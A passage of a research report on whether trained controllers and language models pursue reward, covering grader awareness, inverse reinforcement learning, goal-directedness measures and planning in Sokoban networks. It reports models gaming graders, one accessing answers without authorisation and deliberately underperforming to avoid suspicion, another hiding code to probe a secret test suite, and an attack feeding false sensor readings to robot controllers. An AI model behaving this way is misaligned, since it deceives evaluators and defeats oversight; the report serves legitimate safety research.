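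A large grader gap does not show which motive produced it, and the altered-reward test has the same limit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that focusing specifically on reward overlooks similar motivations that are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model whose goal is to be deployed would follow the grader whenever it expected high scores to lead to deployment. It would show a grader gap, but might behave quite differently from a pure reward-seeker once deployment was certain.

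### Grader awareness in newer models

Like o3, some 2026 models think about graders, though most of the evidence concerns awareness of a grader rather than obedience to one. Højmark and colleagues collect several findings from system cards, the reports developers publish when they release a model. Early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adapted their answers to it. A monitor that reads the network's internal activity also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

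Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5 come closer to showing that such awareness affects behaviour. Simple classifiers trained on the network's activity could distinguish environments that were easy to exploit for reward from those that were not, and the distinction grew over training. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model acted differently and earned less reward, which suggests it was using the representation to score well. The fall in reward is weaker evidence by itself, because interfering with a network can also make it worse at its task in general.

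Two further cases involve cheating. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret test suite. No other public model had a higher rate of detected cheating in METR's standard set-up.

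### Why training might favour reward-seeking

A model can earn high reward without ever thinking about reward, for instance by learning a separate trick for each kind of task. *Physics of RL* uses a small mathematical model to ask when the habit of thinking about the grader would spread instead. Let $p$ be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, $s_R$ the average reward of those attempts, and $s_L$ the average reward when the model relies on skills specific to the task. The core of the model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology:

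$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(1-p)\,(s_R - s_L)$$

If reasoning about reward brings a constant advantage of 0.2, a model that starts out doing it in 1 percent of attempts will do it in half of them after 23 units of time. Starting from 0.01 percent, this takes 46 units. But the advantage is unlikely to stay constant. While reasoning about reward is rare, the task-specific skills get nearly all the practice, and they may become just as effective before it spreads.

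The variety of training environments affects whether a model learns a trick for each environment or a general habit of pleasing graders. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1,000 practice attempts. If all of them use one environment, the trick for that environment gets 1,000 attempts to improve. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each trick gets only 10, while lessons about pleasing graders can carry over from every environment to the others. In the simulations, the habit needed more environments to become dominant when it was rarer at the start, but with enough variety even a very rare habit could do so.

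Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers verified it in experiments with different training setups and models.

The argument that variety favours reward-seeking assumes that the habit is useful early on and carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills do. Readers of *Physics of RL* questioned both assumptions. Knowing what a test checks may be of little use to a model that cannot write the program, in which case it might be better for training to improve its programming directly. Drives specific to one kind of task might also make the best strategies for that task easier to find. And variety should favour all broadly useful skills, including arithmetic, not just reward-seeking.

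The rise in o3's grader gap is consistent with this argument about variety but does not test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared different points in one training run and did not vary the mix of environments. A direct test would be to train copies of the same model on narrower and wider sets of tasks, using the same amount of compute, and compare their grader gaps.

If a language model does learn to seek reward, the remedy that worked for the coin-collecting controllers may fail. Moving the coin in a few training levels helped because running to the right then earned less reward. Designers can't construct a similar task for a model that pursues the grader's approval, since the grader decides the reward in every task. Training penalises such a model only when it misjudges what the grader wants, which teaches it to predict the grader better.

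## Can the controller's behaviour be written as the pursuit of a reward?

The altered-reward test and the grader gap both check whether the controller pursues a goal that researchers suspect. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the controller's behaviour and looks for an *implicit reward*, a reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal or nearly so. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the idea to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer could recover a controller's cost function from its optimal behaviour. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s.

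Any controller's behaviour can trivially be written as the pursuit of some reward. If every action in every state brings the same reward, all policies are optimal because none can do better than any other. A reward of 1 for the action the controller would take in each state, and 0 for any other action, also fits any policy. The useful question is therefore how far behaviour narrows down the reward.

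### Rewards that explain a fixed policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Suppose the reward $R$ depends only on the state, and call the policy's chosen action in each state $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $V$ the list of state values under the policy. The policy is optimal if no other action would lead, on average, to a more valuable next state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this condition as $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$. Since $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, it becomes

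$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

For example, suppose a room is warm after a step with the heating on and cold after a step with it off, and the controller always keeps the heating on. The condition then reduces to $R(\text{warm}) \ge R(\text{cold})$. A reward of 1 for warmth and 0 for cold satisfies it, and so do rewards of 1,000 and 0, or of 0 and 0.

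Ng and Russell chose among the candidate rewards by favouring the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the constant reward, but it is a convention, and the heater's behaviour gives no evidence for it.

### A heater that switches on with probability 0.8

A controller that acts partly at random reveals more, because the probabilities show how strongly it favours one action over another. The usual model is *entropy-regularised*, meaning that the controller earns a bonus for randomness and maximises the expected value of

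$$\sum_t \gamma^t \big[r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. If $v(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under the best policy, that policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] - v(s)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can put any function $v$ into this formula. Each choice gives exactly one reward that makes $\pi$ optimal and makes $v$ the true value of each state.

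Suppose the heater now switches on with probability 0.8 in a cold room and 0.2 in a warm one, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. As before, the room is warm after a step with the heating on and cold after a step with it off. The table shows three rewards that reproduce this behaviour exactly.

| $v$(cold) | $v$(warm) | On, cold room | Off, cold room | On, warm room | Off, warm room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
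| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 10 | −9.2 | −1.6 | −0.6 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 9.8 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −9.2 |

If the warm room has the higher value, switching on in the cold brings a large negative reward that is outweighed by later rewards, whereas if the cold room has the higher value, the reward comes from switching on itself. Both descriptions fit the heater's behaviour, which in the cold room fixes only the total advantage of "on" over "off", including all future rewards, at $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$.

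With two states and two actions, the reward consists of four numbers, one for each action in each state. The policy specifies one independent probability per state, so two of the reward's numbers remain free. In general, with $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ numbers and the policy specifies $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, which leaves $n$ numbers free, one for each state's value.

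The calculation also assumes that the observer knows $\lambda$. Without it, the observer cannot tell a strong preference with careless choices from a weak preference with careful ones.

### Using more than one environment

The three rewards imply different behaviour once the environment changes. Suppose the boiler fails, so the room stays cold whatever the heater does, and the heater adopts the best policy for its reward under these new conditions. Its choice then depends only on the immediate rewards. In a cold room, it would switch on with probability 0.8 if both states had value 0, about 0.0005 if the warm room had value 10, and more than 0.9999 if the cold room had value 10.

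An observer can reverse this reasoning. If the heater switches on half the time after the boiler fails, switching on and staying off must bring the same immediate reward. The advantage of 1.39 therefore came entirely from the prospect of warmth, so $v(\text{warm}) - v(\text{cold}) = 1.39/0.9$, or about 1.54. This determines the reward except for a constant added to every entry, which never affects behaviour.

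Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if an observer sees optimal behaviour for the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors that separate immediate from future rewards, at most one reward fits, up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses the same result in terms of several experts who share a reward. In some problems, a known deadline can also make the reward identifiable, because the controller's behaviour changes as time runs out. But if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policy can cause large errors in the estimated reward.

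The result also assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lets it depend on the next state as well, so many more rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose switching the boiler on warms the room nine times in ten, and the inferred reward for doing so averages 1. The reward could be 1 whatever happens, or 2 when the room warms and −8 when it does not. If the boiler deteriorates and works only half the time, the average stays at 1 under the first reward but falls to −3 under the second.

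Skalse and colleagues proved that an observer could adjust the rewards that fit a controller's behaviour in its original environment to give any average in a new environment, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. This matters for predicting the controller's behaviour in the new environment. It matters less for finding an optimal policy for the original environment, because any reward that fits the behaviour there is enough.

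The reward is also ambiguous in states the controller never visits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to continuous states and actions, and again finds that rewards can change freely in states the observed policy never visits. For example, watching a controller that always keeps its room between 18 and 22 degrees gives little information about what it would do at 35.

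### When the controller may be irrational

All these results assume that the observer knows how the controller turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption. They describe an agent as a pair, a reward and a *planner*, which is whatever process turns that reward into a policy. Any reward can then fit any policy, given a suitable planner. These three pairs produce identical behaviour:

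| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for others |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for others |

Observing a controller in more environments does not necessarily reveal its reward. For example, a heater that maximises a reward for warmth will behave the same way in every house as a heater that minimises the negative of that reward.

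Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity does not exclude such explanations, even though they seem contrived. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. By this measure, the pairs in the table are hardly more complex than the policy itself, while a realistic account of someone's values and biases is longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds very little length, so the account in which a person wants the opposite of what we think is about as simple as the usual one. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language.

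Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about humans. Designers know more about a trained controller because they know that training favoured actions with high reward, so it is unlikely that the network reliably minimises its own implicit reward. But this knowledge comes from the training process, not the behaviour, and it does not guarantee that the controller pursues the reward used in training. The CoinRun controller was also trained for high reward, yet it ran past the coin.

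### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

The best evidence for an inferred reward is that it predicts the controller's behaviour in conditions the observer did not use to infer it. Cao and colleagues make a similar point with the Lucas critique, an argument in economics that a pattern in people's past behaviour may not hold after a government changes its policy. To predict the new behaviour, an economist needs to know what people were trying to achieve.

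Frozen controllers complicate this. Suppose the heater is a fixed table of probabilities that reads only "cold" or "warm". After the boiler fails, it will still switch on with probability 0.8 when the room is cold, because nothing in the table responds to the failure. The reward with both values at 0 predicts this correctly, but only because it is the logarithm of the policy. It would predict the same probabilities in any house, and it gives the observer no information beyond what is already in the table.

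A reward should therefore have to predict the controller's behaviour better than a plain copy of the policy does. Testing this requires readings that the copy does not already cover, or a controller that can detect the change and adapt to it. Brown and Young's maze experiments come close to such a test, because their object scores usually predicted choices between pairs they had held back, which a list of the choices already seen could not have done.

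Even a correct reward may not be enough to predict an agent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an AI system that chooses between two treatments and can predict exactly how each affects its patients' outcomes and blood pressure. It then encounters patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. The table gives the share of good outcomes, calculated from the example's equations, under two causal models that match all the earlier data.

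| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without the second drug, either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first causal model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second causal model | 80% | 40% |

The system has the same goal in every row, but its best choice for the new patients depends on which causal model it has learned, and an observer cannot determine that model from the system's past behaviour.

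Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in a new environment despite this uncertainty. In the medical example, the system's expected advantage for treatment 1 could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Predictions are generally easier when the new condition was common in the data.

In principle, an observer who can design an agent's environments can identify its goal by experiment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the other assumptions this requires: the agent sees everything relevant, maximises its utility perfectly, and generalises perfectly to each new environment. A trained network is unlikely to meet all of them.

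### Measuring how well a reward predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned predictive success into a score, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. For a given reward, the calculation works as follows:

1. For each level of performance that a policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it.
2. Among these policies, choose the one that best predicts the controller's actions.
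3. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

In a Markov decision process, the policies in step 1 differ only in a number $\beta$, which measures how reliably they pick the better action. With $|A|$ actions available at each step, the score is

$$\text{MEG}_R(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

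MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that moves towards cheese with probability 0.8. The same calculation applies to one decision by the heater, if it switches on in a cold room with probability 0.8 and the reward is for warmth. The best prediction assigns 0.8 to "on" and has an average log-probability of $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.50$. Predicting by coin toss gives −0.69, so the heater scores the difference, 0.19. A heater that always switches on scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that switches on half the time scores 0. A heater that switches on with probability 0.2 also scores 0.19, because consistently avoiding a reward raises the score as much as consistently pursuing it.

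Multiplying the reward by 10 does not change the score, because $\beta$ adjusts to compensate. The score is 0 for any reward that the controller cannot affect.

In a test on a small grid with a cliff, the score fell towards 0 as the researchers made the policy's actions more random. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four squares along each of two edges, and trained an optimal policy for each version. The score for the training reward fell as the goal grew, because more policies could do well by accident. The score stayed high when the researchers used a neural network to find the reward that best explained the behaviour. Each policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for only those squares explained its behaviour better than the training reward did. A high score can therefore point to a narrower goal than the one used in training.

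A very simple system can also get a high score. A heater stuck in the "on" position gets the maximum score for a warmth reward if the room always needs heating. The fault would show only in a situation where warmth required some other action. The score covers only the conditions in which researchers measure it. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can score very differently if one early choice takes them to different places.

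The result also depends on which variables the reward is defined over. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some reward defined on its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. The measurement can also miss what a controller is pursuing if nobody thought to include the relevant variable.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue from problems like these that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that it instead describes how well a formal model fits a system. In one of their examples, a mouse's goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its goal-directedness score depends on which description the researcher chooses. In another, two mice respond to each other's decisions, which makes the score much harder to calculate.

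Their criticism weakens any claim that a controller has a certain amount of goal-directedness independent of how someone models it. It applies less to a comparison of two stated rewards on the same decisions, because that comparison shows only which reward predicted the decisions better.

### Outcomes or readings

Such a comparison could help answer this report's question about signals. The observer would infer one reward from the true outcomes and another from the readings the controller receives, then compare how well each predicts the controller's behaviour after someone tampers with the readings. No published experiment appears to have done this. MacDermott and colleagues make the related suggestion of using interventions to separate a system's goal from features that merely accompany it, but leave this to future work.

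Suppose a thermostat heats with probability 0.8 when its reading is below 20 degrees and with probability 0.2 when it is above. A candle then raises the reading to 21 while the room is really at 18. A reward for a real temperature near 20 and a reward for a reading near 20 no longer predict the same behaviour, because the thermostat should heat with probability 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. If it heats in two of the next ten decisions, that result is $4^6$, or 4,096, times as likely under the reward for the reading.

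However, this would not show that the thermostat's goal is the reading, because a controller whose goal was a comfortable room would make the same mistake if it had only this thermometer. The experiment needs a second source of information that the candle does not affect, such as another thermometer. It also needs a third candidate reward, based on the best estimate of the real temperature that the controller could make from both readings.

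| Candidate reward | Candle, one thermometer | Candle, second thermometer accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Real temperature, known perfectly | Heats | Heats |
| Real temperature, inferred from readings | Does not heat | Heats |
| Reading of the main thermometer | Does not heat | Does not heat |

The controller would need training in which the main thermometer sometimes failed and the second one helped. Otherwise it might ignore the second thermometer because it was never useful in training. The observer should also specify all the candidate rewards before the tampering begins and give them the same number of adjustable parameters, since a flexible enough reward can explain any result afterwards. Comparing these rewards with a copy of the policy trained on the same recordings without any reward would show whether the rewards add anything.

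### Inferring the rewards of language models

Most of the main practical attempts to infer a trained model's reward involve language models. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes inverse reinforcement learning as a way to reconstruct objectives that current training leaves opaque. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a *reward model* learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model is then trained to score highly on it without moving too far from its starting point.

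Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tried to recover the reward by comparing a model's answers before and after this training. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_E$ the trained one and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away, the ideal result of training satisfies

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. This resembles the heater's formula, but the whole answer counts as one action and there is no later state to value. The freedom that remains is one constant $c(x)$ per prompt, which doesn't affect how answers to the same prompt compare.

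Beigi and colleagues estimated these probabilities indirectly, by training a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set of five in which the other four came from the original model. To check the result, they tested the method on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models, all of which fall within the ranges.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation between inferred and known rewards | 0.81–0.89 |
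| Pairs of answers that both rewards put in the same order | 83.8–87.8% |
| Overlap between the top tenth of answers under each reward | 88.9–93.2% |
| Win rate of a new model trained on the inferred reward, against the model trained on the known one | 45.8–49.2% |

A win rate of 50 percent would mean that GPT-4 judged the two models equally good. The original model won only 18.2 percent of its comparisons. The inferred reward therefore captured most of what training had changed, though it disagreed with the known reward on about one pair in seven.

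An explicit reward was not necessary to reproduce the behaviour. In a separate comparison, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward network, reached a win rate of 49.6 percent, compared with 48.1 percent for the inferred reward. The advantage of an explicit reward is that people can inspect it. Beigi and colleagues broke theirs down into features and found 22, including restatement and padding, that were linked to needlessly long answers. In a model that refused too many harmless requests, training against the suspect features reduced such refusals from 23.4 to 8.2 percent. To find these features, they needed a small set of answers, typically 100 to 500, that they already knew exploited the reward.

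These tests favoured the method because its formula assumes the same kind of objective that the researchers had used in training, and they could compare the trained model with the model from before training. The results show that behaviour can reveal a lot about a training reward under those conditions. The tests did not alter the signals the model reads or what it believes about its grader, so they do not show that it would pursue the inferred reward in unfamiliar situations.

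*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests prediction more strictly. It first measures how a model ranks outcomes, then gives the model an open-ended task and makes either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome depend on success. If the ranking acted as a reward, the model should do better work for the outcome it ranks higher. Judges who do not know which outcome was at stake assess whether it does. The study reports a gap between measured utility and behaviour, so a consistent set of stated preferences is weak evidence about what will motivate a model during a task.

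### A safety constraint inferred from 20 demonstrations

An inferred objective can help an attacker even if the controller contains nothing like it. Fan, Jiang and colleagues give a clear example in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. They inferred a *constraint*, a score for how unsafe a situation seems, and used it to choose false sensor readings.

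The attacker had recordings of 20 safe episodes and could practise in a matching environment. It saw the current readings and could change each one by a limited amount. It could not see the controller's weights or try out inputs on the controller, and it had no labels showing which situations were unsafe. It inferred the constraint by comparing the situations in the recordings with those that its own, less experienced policy got into.

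The researchers tested five simulated controllers at three limits on the size of the false readings. In 12 of the 15 conditions, the attack caused more safety violations than every random attack with the same access. In 7 of those 12, it also did more damage than two attacks that used the controller's estimates of future reward and safety cost.

In one task, a car had to stay inside a boundary for 300 steps. At the largest limit, the average number of steps it spent outside rose from about 1 to 125. The controllers' task rewards were often a poor indicator of such violations. In the driving simulator, reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7 while the average number of speeding steps rose from 0.01 to 11.93.

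To check whether the constraint itself mattered, the researchers shuffled the labels separating safe recordings from the attacker's practice runs, then inferred new constraints from the shuffled data. The table shows the average safety cost per episode. For this comparison only, the attacks with a constraint could use the controller's weights.

| Attack | Car, circle | Car, straight | Drone, circle | Drone, straight |
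|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random readings | 39.1 | 34.0 | 11.7 | 128.8 |
| Constraint from shuffled labels | 52.8 | 49.8 | 14.9 | 83.9 |
| Inferred constraint | 100.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 267.1 |

The inferred constraint did more damage in all four tasks, so it had captured something about safety that the shuffled ones had not.

The attack also worked on a small physical robot driving around an indoor track. The researchers altered the processed camera and motion data before it reached the controller, and the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It left the track in 10 of 25 runs under two other attacks that had the same access but only tried to change its actions, and in none of 25 runs with random changes or no attack.

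Withholding or spoiling the recordings may not protect controllers much. When the researchers added noise or random behaviour to the recordings, the attack became weaker in some tasks but up to 25 times more damaging in one. Penalising controllers for reacting to small changes in their readings worked better. One version reduced the attack's safety cost on the circular car task from 96.8 to 0.8, but this kind of training also cut a drone's normal task reward from 1,137 to 553.

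This is the closest published result to a test of an inferred objective under tampering, because the constraint helped select readings that led the controllers into danger. But it does not show that the controllers represent such a constraint. The attacker needed to know which situations were dangerous and roughly how a competent policy would respond to a false reading. A controller that had learned safe habits would be vulnerable in the same way as one that checked each action against a safety limit.

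The attack was typically about as damaging when the recordings came from a different controller. Across 11 pairs of separately trained controllers, the researchers inferred the constraint from one controller's recordings and attacked the other. The median ratio of the resulting damage to the damage from using the target's own recordings was 1.03. The constraint therefore seems to describe the task that all these controllers had learned. Finding out whether any of them represents the constraint would require looking inside the network.

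## Does a controller search internally for ways to satisfy a proxy?

One maze controller may head for the top right corner out of habit, while another compares several routes and picks the one that ends there. If they take the same paths, nobody can distinguish them by recording their behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues therefore based their definition of an *optimiser* on what happens inside the network. A system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

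Training is an optimiser too, since it searches for weights that earn a high reward. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimiser* and the objective it uses its *mesa-objective*. The term describes the kind of algorithm the whole network runs, not a separate agent inside it.

A network is a mesa-optimiser pursuing a proxy only if it searches, it represents an objective, and that objective differs from the true reward. A controller can meet some of these conditions without the others. *Selection vs Control* describes a guided missile that tracks its target in a simple model of the world but steers by a formula, so it represents an objective without comparing plans. The CoinRun controller pursued a proxy, but perhaps only because it had a habit of moving right. The cooling controller searches for low energy use at every step, but engineers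 wrote both the search and the objective.

Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search gives a system a coherent objective, though they were unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. *Selection vs Control* argues that a controller could be severely misaligned even without search, although it would not explicitly plan to turn against its designers.

*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) notes that a short chess program that looks ahead could replace a long book of memorised openings, so training that favours compact solutions may favour search. But search takes a lot of computation. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, so it would have to learn the same evaluation step again in every layer that used it. A language model that writes out its reasoning is less limited, because it can read its own intermediate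 results.

### Networks that learn while they run

Networks with frozen weights that get better at a bandit task as they play seem to run a learning algorithm of their own. In 2020, Demski argued that such networks were a reason to worry about controllers that do no explicit search. Unlike a thermostat, which follows one simple rule, a network with its own reinforcement learning algorithm could adapt to new situations and behave in ways not seen in training. Training might produce such an algorithm because the outer rewards are rare and an inner algorithm can supply faster feedback. Hubinger's simpler explanation was that the training algorithm updates the weights only after the controller has acted, so any learning the controller needs before then has to happen inside the network.

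The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that basic theory predicts these results. If the best lever changes from session to session, a good policy has to depend on earlier rewards, just as a good Pong policy has to depend on the ball's position. The improvement is therefore almost no evidence that the weights encode a search.

The two-lever example supports Shah. After one pull, a planner could list all 512 ways of making the remaining nine pulls, add up the rewards from each, and choose the best. The policy that changes lever after a zero would pull exactly the same levers with no search and hardly any memory.

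Demski also gave an example in which learning is hard to distinguish from having a good model. Suppose a frozen network predicts the weather. If long wet spells are more likely to continue, the network should predict rain more confidently after each wet day, which looks like learning from examples. If the weather patterns themselves keep changing, a good predictor has to adapt to so many patterns that it begins to resemble a general learning algorithm. There is no obvious point at which a new optimiser appears. Demski later decided that the bandit results were only weak evidence for mesa-optimisation, but was still more worried about it after the debate.

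Shah's argument answers only part of the concern, because an adaptable controller can cause harm whether or not it searches. Adaptability comes in degrees, though, and the lever policy has too little to be dangerous. The risk depends on how many kinds of situation a controller can adapt to, which a bandit task barely tests.

Another participant questioned whether the difference between search and control matters much in practice. Someone who can't do calculus may still get good answers from well-tuned linear estimates, and a network might similarly approximate a search using parts that only do control. This is plausible for situations like those in training. Demski expected controllers without search to behave less coherently in unfamiliar situations, but had low confidence in this.

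A network's size limits how many answers it can store instead of searching for them. A table with the right answer for every $n$-bit input needs up to $2^n$ entries, whereas a circuit that runs a $T$-step search need only be somewhat larger than $T$. For 100-bit inputs, the table could need about $10^{30}$ entries, so a circuit for a billion-step search would be far smaller. However, rules of thumb might take up less space than either and fail only in rare cases, and training may well produce those instead.

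Researchers also disagree about what counts as search. Some use the word only for processes that generate and score candidates. Others include any general method that takes a problem and returns a good solution, as humans often do after considering only a few dozen possibilities. NicholasKees and janus point out that a chess player may search through threats to deal with instead of moves. An experimenter who looked only for candidate moves inside a network could miss this kind of search.

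### Gains from extra computation

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network called the DRC to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without building in a model of the game or a search procedure. The network has three layers with memory and runs them three times before each move. It solved more levels when it received the opening board repeatedly before it had to move, which Guez and colleagues took as a sign of planning.

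Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the DRC. Giving the network six extra steps of thinking at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7 percent, and levels with long solutions benefited most. On levels it solved only with this extra time, the network placed its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have the extra steps.

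The network also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Giving it six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. In another test, the researchers replaced each circle with an equal number of thinking steps, and in at least 60 percent of levels the network then followed its original path for 30 steps or more. When they trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty, those networks replaced some of the circling with standing still. The circles therefore seem to be mostly a way of getting more computing time.

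None of this requires the network to compare plans. The DRC's layers mainly pass information between neighbouring squares, so even a network that built a single route by fixed rules would need several rounds to extend that route across the board. The benefit of extra time was also unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine in a level. If the network does search, it probably searches differently from A*.

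### Decoding future moves

A stronger test looks for future moves in the network's activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) did this for a DRC using *linear probes*, simple classifiers that work from weighted sums of activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never".

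The main probes read only the 32 activations for the square in question and had 160 parameters each, so they could hardly solve the puzzle themselves. They did far better than probes that read the board directly. A probe in Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study predicted more than 90 percent of box movements 50 steps ahead.

Bush and colleagues also followed the decoded plans over time. The plans became more accurate when the network had five steps of computation before moving. In one example, the network first planned a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the short route was infeasible. In another, it changed which target each box would go to.

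A decoded plan may still be a by-product that has no effect on the network's actions. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe that appears to detect whether a chess king is safe but may be responding to the number of pieces left on the board. This doubt remains even if the decoded plan improves over time, because a by-product of the real computation would become more accurate along with it.

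### Editing the plan

Editing the decoded plan and observing the network's next actions tests whether the plan affects what the network does. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the activations so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and a square at the start of the long route read as the direction that led along it. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the level by the long route, and compared the results with those of similarly sized edits in random directions in activation space.

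| Layer edited | Agent's route, decoded direction | Agent's route, random | Box's route, decoded direction | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The decoded directions worked much better than random ones, and examples of the edited plans showed the network planning the long route before taking it. But the random edits also succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely between sets. Some of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the usual plan, which leaves only the long route available.

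In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of the experiment on standard difficult levels. Edits to the decoded box directions changed the agent's action as intended 49.3 percent of the time, compared with 7.1 percent for edits to the agent's own directions. The figure for boxes rose to 82.5 percent when they counted an edit as successful if any alternative direction worked without leaving a box obviously stuck. The network tended to resist edits that would have left a box stuck in this way. If the researchers stopped enforcing a poor plan partway through, the network usually formed and followed a better one.

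These edits show that the network has a plan and acts on it, but it could have a plan without searching for one. Editing the route stored in a car's navigation system would change where the car went, whether the system had compared several routes or copied one from a list. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They found no sign that the DRC assigned a value to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search in this sense.

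### Tracing the plan through the weights

A year later, a partly overlapping team reached a different conclusion by studying the weights themselves. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that researchers could read the DRC's plan without probes. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. In 59 of them, high values mark the future path of a box or of the agent. The network builds a plan as follows:

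1. Short path segments appear next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Learned connections extend these segments a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a segment and can erase it.
4. Where segments disagree about which way to go from a square, they suppress one another until only the strongest remains.

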